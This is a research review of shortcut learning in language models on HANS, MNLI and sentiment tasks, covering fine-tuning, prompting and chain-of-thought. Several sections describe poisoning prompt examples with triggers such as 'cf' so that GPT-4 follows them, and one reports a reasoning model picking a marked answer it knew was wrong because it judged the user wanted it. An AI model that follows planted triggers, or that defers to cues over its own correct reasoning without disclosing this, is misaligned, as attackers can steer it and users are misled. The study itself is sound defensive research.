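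Part of MT-NLG's early failure had little to do with grammar. Without examples, it gave "True" and "False" a combined probability of only about 70%, which two examples raised to 100%. It was also strongly biased toward one of the two answers by default, and Smith and colleagues think this bias came from its pretraining text. They do not name the answer, but they write that such biases at first made the model very susceptible to the three HANS rules, which points to "True". With two examples, however, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 73% when both were entailed pairs, which suggests that the model was by then answering "False" too often.

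Using more examples and moving the threshold between the two answers raised accuracy to 78.6%. Moving the threshold does not change how well the model handles grammar, so some of the earlier errors must have come from its preference for one answer.

Smith and colleagues then measured accuracy on each of HANS's 30 sentence types, with 32 examples in the prompt and a correction for the answer preference. These are the averages for each rule, with the gaps calculated before rounding.

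| Rule | Entailed | Not entailed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 63.8 | 97.5 | −33.7 |
| Subsequence | 84.0 | 60.9 | 23.1 |
| Constituent | 76.1 | 70.3 | 5.9 |
| All | 74.6 | 76.2 | −1.6 |

The overall gap is close to zero, as expected after the correction, but it combines large gaps in opposite directions. MT-NLG answered "True" more often on subsequence pairs, where the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, than on lexical overlap pairs. This held for both entailed pairs (84.0% against 63.8%) and non-entailed pairs (39.1% against 2.5%). Reliance on a cue would produce this pattern, and Smith and colleagues conclude that the model relied at least partly on such cues.

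GPT-3's results fit this explanation less well, because its accuracy on entailed pairs was about the same for all three rules. Its errors may be due more to the difficulty of particular sentences. But each rule has its own sentence types, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the cue.

Some of MT-NLG's errors resemble human ones. It got only 26.2% right on non-entailed pairs like "The managers heard the secretary resigned" → "The managers heard the secretary", which mislead human readers too. It also made errors unlike human ones, accepting only 45.6% of entailed pairs like "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" → "The secretaries saw the actors".

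Longer prompts raised accuracy substantially when Smith and colleagues allowed examples from the same template as the test pair, but tended to lower it when they excluded those examples. They concluded that in-context learning does not automatically solve overfitting on narrow data. BERT had also improved on HANS after training on HANS templates.

In a question-answering test, Si and colleagues found less sensitivity to the examples in the prompt. GPT-3 averaged 77.2 whether its examples came from the test datasets or from different ones. The researchers suggest that examples mainly show the model what the task is. The two findings are compatible if the model learns something more specific only from prompts that match the test items very closely, down to the sentence template.

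### Fine-tuning and prompting the same model

Neither 2022 study can show that prompting caused the improvement, because the models also differed in size, pretraining text and architecture. Si and colleagues acknowledge they do not know which difference explains GPT-3's smaller drops. Experiments that prompt and fine-tune the same model can isolate the effect of prompting.

Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, did this with RoBERTa-large. They first gave it each task as a fill-in-the-blank question, with no training, and then fine-tuned it on 512 examples per label. In a third version, they added a penalty for moving the weights away from their pretrained values:

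loss = α × (task loss) + (1 − α) × (λ/2) × Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value before fine-tuning, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The Scramble test in the table is another word-overlap test, for models trained on SNLI.

| Accuracy (%) | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 51.1 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
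| HANS | 62.6 | 54.8 | 60.2 |
| SNLI | 49.7 | 88.1 | 87.6 |
| Scramble | 64.7 | 50.1 | 55.4 |

Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on both overlap tests, and median accuracy fell below 10% on the HANS pairs that break the lexical overlap rule. The penalty recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy on HANS and a third on Scramble. This directly supports the idea, which Si and colleagues also proposed, that leaving the pretrained weights alone protects a model. However, the untuned model got only about half of the MNLI pairs right.

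Larger decoders gave a different result. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) tested seven OPT models, decoders with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same data. They prompted and fine-tuned each model with 16 examples from MNLI or from RTE, a smaller NLI dataset, and then tested it on the lexical overlap part of HANS.

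Mosbach and colleagues found that fine-tuning beat prompting by 9 points with MNLI examples and 12 with RTE examples at 6.7 billion parameters, and by 8 and 11 points at 13 billion. At 30 billion, the two methods were about equal. But when the researchers compared the prompted 30-billion model with a fine-tuned 350-million one, a size gap closer to the one between GPT-3 and RoBERTa-large, prompting led by 7 and 9 points. A difference in model size can therefore make prompting look more robust than fine-tuning when it is not.

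Mosbach and colleagues selected the models behind these figures by their accuracy on ordinary validation data. Some of their plots favour fine-tuning more strongly, but those plots show models selected by their HANS scores, which gives fine-tuning an unfair advantage.

Mosbach and colleagues also found that the larger OPT models did better on HANS as the number of fine-tuning examples rose to 128, whereas RoBERTa-large had got worse with more data. They attribute this difference to size. They did not fine-tune on all of MNLI, where thousands of examples support the overlap rule, or report results for the subsequence and constituent rules, where GPT-3 had its largest gaps.

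## Cues planted in the prompt's examples

A random prompt of 16 examples usually contains too few word-overlap pairs to show the cue that misled BERT. But experimenters can add a cue deliberately and test whether the model uses it. An early study reported that larger models rely more on such cues, the opposite of the trend among fine-tuned encoders on HANS.

### A sentence added to the positive examples

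That study is *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, by Tang, Kong and colleagues. They picked one label and a trigger, which was a word or sentence irrelevant to the task. They added the trigger to the prompt examples with that label, and then to test items with the other label. An invented prompt for film reviews illustrates the method.

| | Review | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | A warm, funny story. This is a shortcut. | positive |
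| Example 2 | The plot never gets going. | negative |
| Example 3 | Both leads are wonderful. This is a shortcut. | positive |
| Example 4 | Dull from start to finish. | negative |
| Test item | A tedious waste of two hours. This is a shortcut. | ? |

Two rules fit the four examples equally well. The label could depend on the sentiment or on the last sentence. For the test item, the first rule gives "negative" and the second gives "positive". Every item in the cue-reversed test set has this conflict, so a model that followed only the second rule would score 0%.

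The main experiments used four examples per prompt, with the trigger at the end of the text. The trigger was either the sentence above or a common word, "movie" (the paper also gives it as "water"). Tang and colleagues ranked candidate prompts by validation accuracy and averaged the results of the ten best. They tested two GPT-2 models and four OPT models on SST-2, two other sets of reviews (MR for films and CR for products) and OLID, a set of social media posts labelled offensive or not.

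Two controls show that the trigger does little harm unless it is in both the prompts and the test items. Adding it only to the prompts changed accuracy by less than 5 points in 35 of 36 cases, and by 6.4 points in the other. Adding it only to the test items changed accuracy by less than 4 points. When it was in both, accuracy often fell much more. GPT2-large's accuracy on MR fell from 63.5% to 22.0% with the word trigger, far below the 50% that guessing would give.

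These are the results for OPT, averaged over the four datasets. The averages are not in the paper but follow from its figures.

| OPT size | Ordinary accuracy | Drop, word trigger | Accuracy left | Drop, sentence trigger | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 84.1 | 8.8 | 75.3 | 29.6 | 54.5 |
| 2.7B | 82.7 | 5.4 | 77.3 | 30.9 | 51.9 |
| 6.7B | 86.8 | 9.4 | 77.4 | 29.5 | 57.3 |
| 13B | 90.0 | 18.9 | 71.1 | 32.9 | 57.1 |

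When the prompt had eight examples, adding the trigger to one of them lowered accuracy more than adding it to all four examples with the chosen label. Tang and colleagues see this as a remarkable ability to find shortcuts. A simpler possibility is that the models copied the label of the example most like the test item. If only one example ends with "This is a shortcut.", that example is the closest match.

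### Does reliance grow with size?

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use the trigger. This seems clearest in their GPT-2 results, where the word trigger lowered accuracy by an average of 1.0 point for GPT2-base and 33.7 points for GPT2-large. But GPT2-base was already near chance on ordinary reviews (50% to 52%), so its small drop doesn't show that it is robust. A model at chance can still fall below 50% if it picks up the trigger, as GPT2-base did once, when the sentence trigger lowered its accuracy on CR from 52.4% to 9.9%.

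The OPT models were a better test because they could all do the task. With the word trigger, OPT-13B's average drop was about twice that of any smaller model, but the drop did not rise steadily with size among the other three. With the sentence trigger, the average drop was nearly the same for all four models, but this average combined opposite results. OPT-13B had the smallest drop of the four on CR (34.6 points, against 49.2 to 58.6) and the largest on the other three datasets together (32.4, against 21.7 to 22.9).

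The evidence for a size effect in OPT comes from one model, OPT-13B, which had the largest accuracy drop in six of eight tests, partly because it started with higher accuracy. With the sentence trigger, it still got more cue-reversed items right than the two smallest models. The best support for a size effect is that it got the fewest right with the word trigger.

The paper concludes that larger models also rely more on planted cues in information extraction, where the models had to find a film's director or a flight's departure date in a text. The researchers put a trigger such as "##" around the answer in the prompt examples and around a wrong word or name in the test items. Over two datasets and two triggers, the average drop was 9.2 points for OPT-1.3B, 8.5 for OPT-2.7B, 4.4 for OPT-6.7B and 5.5 for OPT-13B, so the two larger OPT models relied on the trigger less than the two smaller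 ones. Only the GPT-2 pair supports the paper's conclusion, with drops of 9.2 points for the base model and 18.3 for the large one.

### Two features that predict the label equally well

In Tang and colleagues' prompts, the labels "positive" and "negative" showed the intended task. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) removed this hint by using the labels 1 and 0. In one prompt, eight positive reviews ended with an exclamation mark and had the label 1, while eight negative reviews ended with a period and had the label 0. The model was then tested on 1,200 reviews in which sentiment and punctuation disagreed. Accuracy on this cue-reversed test set is the share of answers that follow sentiment, and the remaining answers follow punctuation.

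The two models compared are versions of GPT-3. Davinci is a base model, and text-davinci-002 is a later version with instruction tuning and different pretraining data. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the cue, first with examples alone and then with an added instruction to use the cue.

| Intended feature and cue | davinci | text-davinci-002 | davinci, instructed | text-davinci-002, instructed |
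|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment / final punctuation | 1.7 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 15.6 |
| Sentiment / length | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 18.9 |
| Sentiment / words in capitals | 8.0 | 1.6 | 18.5 | 38.3 |
| Sentiment / film or restaurant | 43.9 | 7.6 | 22.4 | 98.9 |
| Entailment / word overlap | 69.5 | 39.2 | 63.3 | 35.4 |
| Entailment / negation word | 41.9 | 34.7 | 48.0 | 63.4 |

(The figure of 15.6 may be a misprint for 14.6, because the paper pairs it with 85.4% for sentiment.)

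Both models almost always chose sentiment over punctuation, although nothing in the prompt favoured sentiment. But davinci followed word overlap rather than entailment in 69.5% of cases, and text-davinci-002 did so in 39.2%. One reading is that models rely on a cue more when the intended feature is hard for them to recognize, and that entailment is harder to recognize than sentiment.

Instructions changed text-davinci-002's choice of feature much more than davinci's, and they worked best for features that concern meaning. An instruction to separate film reviews from restaurant reviews raised the share of text-davinci-002's answers that followed topic from 7.6% to 98.9%. When told to use punctuation, the model still followed sentiment about 85% of the time. Instructions to judge entailment instead of overlap somewhat lowered the share of answers that followed overlap, from 39.2% to 29.1% for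 text-davinci-002 and from 69.5% to 62.1% for davinci.

Examples could influence a model even less than instructions did. Si and colleagues replaced half the reviews in the prompt with ones whose labels matched their punctuation but not their sentiment. Davinci followed punctuation in 26.9% of cases, but text-davinci-002 did so in only 2.0%. A strong preference for sentiment protects a model from a cue in the prompt, but it also keeps the model from learning an unusual task that the user intends.

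These results do not easily fit a simple rule that larger models follow planted cues more. Davinci has over 13 times as many parameters as OPT-13B, yet punctuation hardly affected it. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and cues. Many ordinary reviews end with an exclamation mark, but the sentence "This is a shortcut." would be odd in any review.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two kinds of prompt

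*DecodingTrust* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with cues taken from HANS. For each of six sentence types, the researchers wrote prompts containing eight entailed pairs of that type and eight non-entailed pairs from SNLI. Other prompts reversed these labels. The test set for each type had 1,000 entailed and 1,000 non-entailed pairs of that type. As in HEUR, the measure is the difference in accuracy between the two halves, but here it is an absolute value.

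Each cell in the table gives this gap in points, first with no examples, then with examples that link the type to entailment, and then with examples that link it to non-entailment.

| Sentence type | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 1 / 6 / 8 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Relative clause (lexical overlap) | 16 / 7 / 9 | 2 / 1 / 1 |
| Relative clause (subsequence) | 10 / 23 / 6 | 9 / 1 / 0 |
| Prepositional phrase | 16 / 11 / 22 | 8 / 0 / 0 |
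| Clause after a verb | 81 / 86 / 30 | 84 / 66 / 98 |
| Adverb | 85 / 92 / 39 | 29 / 39 / 5 |

On the first four types, the prompts left GPT-4 with almost no gap, and sometimes removed one it had before. Misleading prompts helped it because their examples were correctly labelled and showed what the task was. GPT-3.5 kept a gap in every case. The newer and generally more capable model therefore relied less on the cue, against the trend that Tang and colleagues reported. (OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models, so this is not a clean test of size.)

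The exception is the clause after a verb, as in "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted", which does not entail that the tourists shouted. When the prompt linked this type to non-entailment, GPT-4's accuracy was 51% and its gap was 98 points, which means it gave nearly every pair the same answer. GPT-4's gap was already 84 points without any examples, apparently because the model leaned towards non-entailment. GPT-3.5 seems to have leaned the other way, since the same prompt narrowed its gap from 81 points to 30.

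A second experiment in *DecodingTrust* gave the opposite ranking. In one version, the researchers took 16 negative film reviews, added a trigger to eight of them and changed those eight labels to "positive". The trigger was either the meaningless token "cf" or the sentence "I watch this 3D movie". GPT-4 then labelled 89% of test reviews containing "cf" as "positive", compared with 30% for GPT-3.5. With the sentence as the trigger, the rates were 97% for GPT-4 and 22% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy on reviews without a trigger stayed at 95%.

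In the HANS prompts, both the cue and the real task explain the labels, and GPT-4 mostly followed the task. In the altered film reviews, sentiment cannot explain why eight negative reviews are labeled "positive", but the trigger can, and GPT-4 found the only rule that fits all 16 examples. Whether this counts as reliance on a spurious cue depends on what the user meant. It is a failure if an attacker planted the examples, but a user could also define a task with an exception this way. In a weaker version of the experiment, describing the trigger rule in the instructions raised the rate at which GPT-4 followed it from 11% to 100%, and the rate for GPT-3.5 from 17% to 35%.

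The paper also provides evidence on whether models copy the label of the most similar example. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 an example that matched the test pair except for a small edit that changed the correct label. Copying that label would have lowered accuracy, but accuracy rose from 74% without examples to 90% when the edit was in the premise, and from 75% to 88% when it was in the hypothesis. GPT-4's accuracy barely changed. Copying may still explain the behaviour of the much weaker OPT models.

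### Why a better learner can also learn the cue

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) shows that larger models learn more from the labels in a prompt. The study reversed the labels in the examples, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and negative reviews "positive", but scored the models' answers against the correct labels. Small models mostly ignored the reversal and answered from prior knowledge. Text-davinci-002's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when all the labels were reversed, because it had learned the new rule. The same ability to learn an arbitrary rule from examples would help a model learn that "cf" means "positive".

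Even examples with correct labels can teach the wrong rule. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tasks on which larger models do worse, includes one called Hindsight Neglect. The model reads about a bet and has to say whether taking it was the right decision. In all ten examples, good bets win and bad bets lose, so the outcome predicts the answer as well as the odds do. In a test item, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5, and happens to win. The expected value is

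0.94 × (−50) + 0.06 × 5 = −46.70 dollars

so the right answer is no, but the outcome suggests yes. Small models guessed. Many larger ones fell below chance because they had picked up the outcome rule. GPT-4 did well.

A simple model reproduces this fall and recovery. Let t be the chance that a model can work out the intended answer, s the chance that it has picked up the cue, and w the chance that it follows the cue when it has both. If it has neither, it guesses between two labels. Assuming t and s are independent,

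accuracy with the cue reversed = t(1 − s) + ts(1 − w) + ½(1 − t)(1 − s)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a weak model has t = s = 0. It scores 50%. A mid-level model that detects the cue much more easily than the task, with t = 0.2, s = 0.8 and w = 0.5, scores 20%. A strong model that detects both but usually follows the task, with t = s = 0.95 and w = 0.1, scores 86%. Better learning from context raises s, which lowers the score while t is low or w is high. Si and colleagues came close to measuring w for sentiment and punctuation, two features that GPT-3 can probably detect.

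*Inverse Scaling* describes similar stages, in which small models can do neither task, larger ones can do only the easier, unintended one, and still larger ones might manage the intended one. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) supports the last stage. It added the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM and found that performance on six of the eleven tasks, including Hindsight Neglect, fell with size and then rose again. Performance on four others kept falling. A trend from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, like OPT's, is therefore a poor basis for predictions about much larger models.

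There is also a theoretical argument that the risk does not simply disappear with model size. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) concludes that smaller models concentrate on the most important hidden features, while larger ones cover more features and so are more easily distracted. In the formula, covering more features raises s, but this does not determine how t and w change.

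### Tests on newer models

Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning*, used the position of the answer as the cue. They gave models two-option example questions whose answer was always A, followed by a question whose answer was B. With 25 examples, average accuracy over four tasks fell by 22 points for Llama 3 8B and 3.5 points for Llama 3 70B. In the Qwen1.5 family, the larger model was affected more: average accuracy fell by 5.5 points for the 72B model and did not change for the 7B model.

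The Qwen result comes entirely from the maths questions, where the scores are odd. Llama 3 70B got only 28% of these right with ordinary prompts, although guessing between two options should give 50%. Without the maths questions, scores fall by an average of 19.3 points for the small Llama model and 3.3 for the large one, and by 2.0 and 0.0 points for the small and large Qwen models. The larger model in each family then relies on the pattern no more than the smaller one does.

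Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, put a black square next to the correct option in each prompt example, then next to an option that might be wrong in the test question. They tested ordinary models and reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length before answering. Even with this training, reasoning models typically switched to the cued answer about 10% to 30% of the time across all the cues in the study, compared with 1% to 5% from random variation.

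It sometimes revealed the cue. Among answers that switched because of the square, DeepSeek R1 described the square's influence in 25% and a Gemini 2.0 reasoning model in 35%, compared with 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the ordinary models. In one response, the Gemini model calculated the right answer but chose the marked option because it concluded that the user wanted it to, which is the case that w describes.

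Cues in examples seem to share a mechanism with more direct hints. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied four kinds of cue in multiple-choice questions, including a prompt example that showed the same question with a wrong answer and a user's remark such as "I think the answer is B". They looked for attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between positions in the text, that carried the three cues other than the wrong example. They then reset the eight strongest heads to their values without a cue. This reversed 93% of the errors that the wrong example had caused in Llama 3.1 8B and 69% in Gemma 2 9B, while resetting random heads reversed 1% to 6% on average. The exact percentages are uncertain because each test had only 32 to 40 errors. The overlap still suggests that a wrong example misleads these models partly by pointing to an option, as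 a user's remark does, and not only by teaching them a rule.

Training against one cue gives only limited protection from others. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), the same three researchers trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to give the same answer with and without a user's suggestion. All four training methods reduced the influence of that cue. They reduced the influence of five other kinds of cue, including wrong examples and misleading squares, by less, and one method barely changed it in Llama. When the suggestion came before the answer options, training weakened correct suggestions about as much as wrong ones.

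## Llama 2 Chat, GPT-4 and others on six kinds of cue

Even a prompt without planted triggers can contain a spurious cue in the text that the model has to judge. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built a collection of tests for such cues, called Shortcut Suite, and ran it on eight models from 2023. They concluded that larger models rely on shortcuts more, with or without examples in the prompt, and that chain-of-thought prompting notably reduces this reliance. Their figures support the first conclusion only for some prompts, and some of what they count as reliance may have another cause.

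### The tests

| Cue | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The actor was encouraged by the lawyer. | The actor encouraged the lawyer. |
| Subsequence | The manager near the professor recommended the bankers. | The professor recommended the bankers. |
| Constituent | Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited. | The student waited. |
| Negation | They are all quotations from the ... Book of Aunt Ruth. | ... quotations from the Old Testament and green is not red. |
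| Position | "Red is red" five times, then: "Wait here," I was ordered. | He told me to come with him. |
| Style | Thou and thy friends are not welcome here, said he. | Severn said the people were not welcome there. |

The first three sets come from HANS and have 3,000 pairs each, half of them entailed. The other three are altered versions of 3,000 MNLI pairs with equal numbers of each label. For the negation set, Yuan and colleagues added one of six phrases, such as "and up is not down", to the end of the hypothesis. For the position set, they added a phrase such as "and true is true" five times, at the start or end of the premise or hypothesis. For the style set, they used a rewriting model to turn the premises into biblical English.

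The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini-Pro, three sizes of Llama 2 Chat (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), ChatGLM3-6B and Mistral-7B. The researchers tested each model with four prompts, which included either no examples or three random MNLI examples, with or without a request to reason step by step. They did no fine-tuning, so any reliance on a cue came from pretraining, the developer's instruction tuning or the three examples.

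For three of the four prompts, every HANS score for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is a multiple of 1/150. This suggests the researchers tested these two models on only 150 pairs per label, so differences of a few points between their scores mean little.

### Size and the HANS gap

These are averages over the three HANS rules, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Llama 2 Chat | MNLI | Entailed | Not entailed | Gap |
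|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no examples | 42.1 | 70.1 | 37.3 | 32.8 |
| 13B, no examples | 54.3 | 98.2 | 16.3 | 81.9 |
| 70B, no examples | 57.7 | 68.8 | 43.1 | 25.6 |
| 7B, three examples | 40.2 | 58.6 | 56.0 | 2.6 |
| 13B, three examples | 59.1 | 92.4 | 24.3 | 68.1 |
| 70B, three examples | 57.8 | 99.8 | 2.8 | 97.0 |

With three examples, the gap grows steadily with model size, but without examples the largest model has the smallest gap. The smallest model, Llama 2 Chat 7B, could barely do the task with examples. It scored only 40.2% on MNLI, so its small gap is not a sign of robustness.

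With the three examples, the 70B model got only 3.6%, 3.1% and 1.6% of the non-entailed pairs right for the three rules. That is about as bad as a fine-tuned BERT, which scored 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments. But without the examples, the 70B model's gap was only 25.6 points. The paper gives no Llama results for other sets of examples, so it is unclear how much the result depends on these three.

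Yuan and colleagues suggest that models pick up biases from the examples, and they tried a different source of examples with GPT-3.5. Its HANS gap was 4.4 points with no examples, 70.0 with MNLI examples and 22.9 with examples from the same kind of test set. In their table, these matching examples beat no examples in seven of the nine scores on the cue sets, and average HANS accuracy rose from 63.0% to 72.0%. These results contradict their claim that matching examples worked less well than none, from which they infer that biases from pretraining outweigh the benefit of examples.

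Llama 3 fits the size trend better. Without examples, the gap was 24.7 points for the 8B model and 43.4 for the 70B model. Their average HANS accuracies were nearly equal, at 71.5% and 71.0%, because the larger model did better on entailed pairs and worse on the others. GPT-4 goes against the trend if it is larger than the Llamas, as seems likely. Its gaps were 11.9 points without examples and 6.5 with them, and its HANS accuracy was about 90% with both prompts.

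In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3.1 base models on HANS and other NLI datasets. Accuracy was poor at every size without examples in the prompt and improved sharply with even one. With examples, the 405B model did best, followed by the 70B and then the 8B. This advantage for larger models does not directly contradict Yuan and colleagues, who tested chat models. Madaan and colleagues also report only overall accuracy, which can rise with size even if the gap does not shrink.

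They also checked whether HANS had leaked into the pretraining data, by searching that data for eight-token sequences from HANS. They found almost none, so memorization is an unlikely reason for high HANS scores in models trained on this text. But the check covered only two models that they had trained themselves, so it does not rule out memorization in GPT-4.

### A preference for "entailment"

With three examples, ChatGLM3-6B scored 100% on entailed pairs and 0% on non-entailed pairs for all three rules. It may have answered "entailment" every time, which would give 33.3% on MNLI, close to its actual score of 35.6%.

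The MNLI score rules out that explanation for Llama 2 Chat 70B. Entailed pairs make up a third of the MNLI set, so they can contribute at most 33.3 points to its accuracy of 57.8%. The other 24.5 points must come from the non-entailed two-thirds, which means that the model correctly rejected at least

24.5 / 66.7 ≈ 37%

of the non-entailed MNLI pairs, compared with 2.8% of those in HANS. Something about the HANS pairs made it answer "entailment" far more often. Word overlap is the obvious candidate, though HANS sentences differ from MNLI's in other ways too.

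Llama 2 Chat 13B also used both labels. Without examples, it accepted at least 95.9% of the entailed pairs for every rule, but it rejected 42.2% of the non-entailed pairs for lexical overlap, 6.0% for subsequence and 0.8% for constituent.

A model's preference for one label can hide its reliance on a cue that points to another. Mistral-7B answered "neutral" too often on ordinary MNLI pairs, and that answer counts as non-entailment on HANS. Its gap without examples was −28.5 points, close to the −33 expected from random guessing. With three examples, the gap was 13.1 points.

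### Are the added phrases misleading or just odd?

The negation set provides evidence that does not depend on word overlap. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% on the original MNLI pairs to 54.3% when the hypothesis ended with a phrase such as "and green is not red". The model also answered "contradiction" more often, as expected if it had linked negation words to that label.

However, a third of the pairs are contradictions, and for these negation points to the right label. Yuan and colleagues do not give accuracy for each label, so the cue gap cannot be calculated. Llama 2 Chat 13B also answered "contradiction" more often, but its accuracy barely changed, from 54.3% to 54.6%.

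The phrases also make the right answer less clear. In logic, adding a tautology to a hypothesis does not change whether the premise entails it. But a reader who expects the premise to support every part of the hypothesis might answer "neutral", because a premise about the Old Testament gives no information about colours. One of the six phrases, "and history never change", is not a tautology.

The position set can serve as a rough control, because it includes pairs with a tautology but no negation word at the end of the hypothesis. The table shows accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting and no examples. (The paper does not name the prompt behind its results by position, but their averages are close to its scores for this one.)

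| Model | Original MNLI | Five phrases without negation | One phrase with negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.3 | 71.2 | 58.3 |
| Gemini-Pro | 72.7 | 62.4 | 65.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.6 | 47.3 | 46.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.7 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 60.3 | 55.1 | 56.6 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 56.3 | 50.8 | 49.2 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 48.9 | 44.1 | 39.1 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 48.0 | 46.3 | 43.8 |

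GPT-4's score fell 23 points with the phrase containing negation and 10 points with the phrases without it, so negation probably had its own effect. For most of the other models, both kinds of phrase lowered scores about equally, which suggests that the odd text was the main problem. The control is imperfect because five repetitions are odder than one phrase, which may hide an effect of negation.

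The same negation phrases reduced accuracy less on film reviews, where a model only has to judge the sentiment. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.2%. Among the Llama 2 Chat models, the loss shrank with size, from 8.0 points for 7B to 4.1 for 13B and 0.7 for 70B, which is the opposite of the paper's general conclusion about size.

The position and style sets are weaker evidence of reliance on cues. Yuan and colleagues don't link repeated phrases or biblical English to any label, so a lower score shows sensitivity to unusual text. Rewriting a premise in biblical English may also change its meaning, and the paper reports no check that the original labels still fit. GPT-4's score fell to 67.4% on the position set and 70.0% on the style set. Seven of the eight models did worst when the repeated phrases came at the start of the premise or hypothesis, and Yuan and colleagues infer that models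 give more weight to the beginning of a text.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

Asking for step-by-step reasoning often changed the balance between labels more than it improved accuracy. Each cell gives average HANS accuracy, then the gap, again calculated from the paper's figures.

| Model | No examples | No examples, with reasoning | Three examples | Three examples, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
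| GPT-4 | 90.5 / 11.9 | 90.6 / 10.9 | 90.8 / 6.5 | 89.9 / 10.4 |
| Gemini-Pro | 73.6 / 18.1 | 69.8 / −0.3 | 74.2 / 41.6 | 66.2 / 37.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.8 / −28.5 | 74.7 / 4.9 | 70.0 / 13.1 | 63.9 / 41.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.0 / 4.4 | 65.2 / 15.8 | 58.8 / 70.0 | 68.5 / 35.3 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 56.0 / 25.6 | 59.3 / 25.4 | 51.3 / 97.0 | 64.0 / 22.2 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 57.3 / 81.9 | 56.5 / −2.3 | 58.4 / 68.1 | 53.0 / 25.4 |
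| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 53.7 / 32.8 | 53.3 / 25.0 | 57.3 / 2.6 | 54.6 / 32.7 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 53.2 / 51.8 | 54.2 / 51.8 | 50.0 / 100.0 | 52.6 / 77.7 |

Yuan and colleagues point out that reasoning raised Llama 2 Chat 13B's accuracy on the non-entailed constituent pairs by 40.9 points. But its accuracy on the entailed constituent pairs fell by 42.0 points, from 95.9% to 53.9%. The model no longer answered "entailment" to nearly every pair, but it hadn't become better at telling the two kinds apart. Llama 2 Chat 70B did improve when given examples. Its gap fell from 97.0 to 22.2 points, and its accuracy rose by almost 13 points.

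The effect of reasoning on GPT-4 depended on the rule. Without examples in the prompt, reasoning raised its accuracy on non-entailed constituent pairs from 80.0% to 94.0% but lowered it on non-entailed subsequence pairs from 73.5% to 61.3%. Reasoning made Llama 3 70B reject too many pairs on the constituent rule. It rejected 71.6% of the non-entailed pairs, up from 11.1%, but accepted only 48.5% of the entailed ones, down from 83.9%.

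Reasoning helped more consistently on the negation set. Every model except Llama 2 Chat 13B scored higher with reasoning, whether or not the prompt had examples. When it did, reasoning raised the scores of GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro by 17.6 points each. On the style set, without examples, four models improved with reasoning and four got slightly or moderately worse.

Yuan and colleagues sorted the errors in the written reasoning into three types, but they do not report how common each one is.

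- In distraction, irrelevant text takes over. One model described a premise as a series of repetitions of "red is red" and overlooked its last clause, "Look, there's a legend here."
- In disguised comprehension, the model restates a sentence with a different meaning. Given "The doctors that believed the managers introduced the bankers", a model read it as saying that the doctors believed the managers had introduced the bankers.
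- In a logical fallacy, the model draws a conclusion that does not follow, for example that a judge who "knew the lawyer thanked the actor" must know the lawyer.

The paper also scores whether the reasoning contradicts itself, using an NLI model to compare every pair of steps. When prompted to reason without examples, GPT-4 got every non-entailed lexical overlap pair right, yet only 11.3% of its explanations counted as consistent. This is probably because explanations often restate both the premise and the hypothesis. If those two sentences contradict each other, the NLI model will find a contradiction even in a correct explanation.

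### HANS-type tests since 2024

No published study seems to have run Shortcut Suite, or HANS with a separate score for each label, on the frontier reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. Wizwand's online leaderboard, *Structural Bias Evaluation on HANS*, includes the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, but only in versions further trained with methods such as preference optimization, so their scores don't show how an ordinary reasoning model would do.

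The closest newer result is for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, it scored 82% on HANS both without examples and with five. On MNLI, it scored 91% without examples and 89% with five. The prompt asked for "Yes" or "No", whereas Yuan and colleagues used three labels, so the 82% does not show that GPT-4o is worse than GPT-4.

GPT-4o had probably been labelling too many non-entailed HANS pairs as entailed, though the paper gives no breakdown by label. Adding a graph of each sentence's meaning to the prompt made the model answer "No" to 1,759 more of the 30,000 pairs, about 6%, and accuracy rose by 5 points, so most of these extra answers must have been right. On MNLI the same change lowered accuracy from 91% to 75%, so the graphs had simply made the model more inclined to answer "No".

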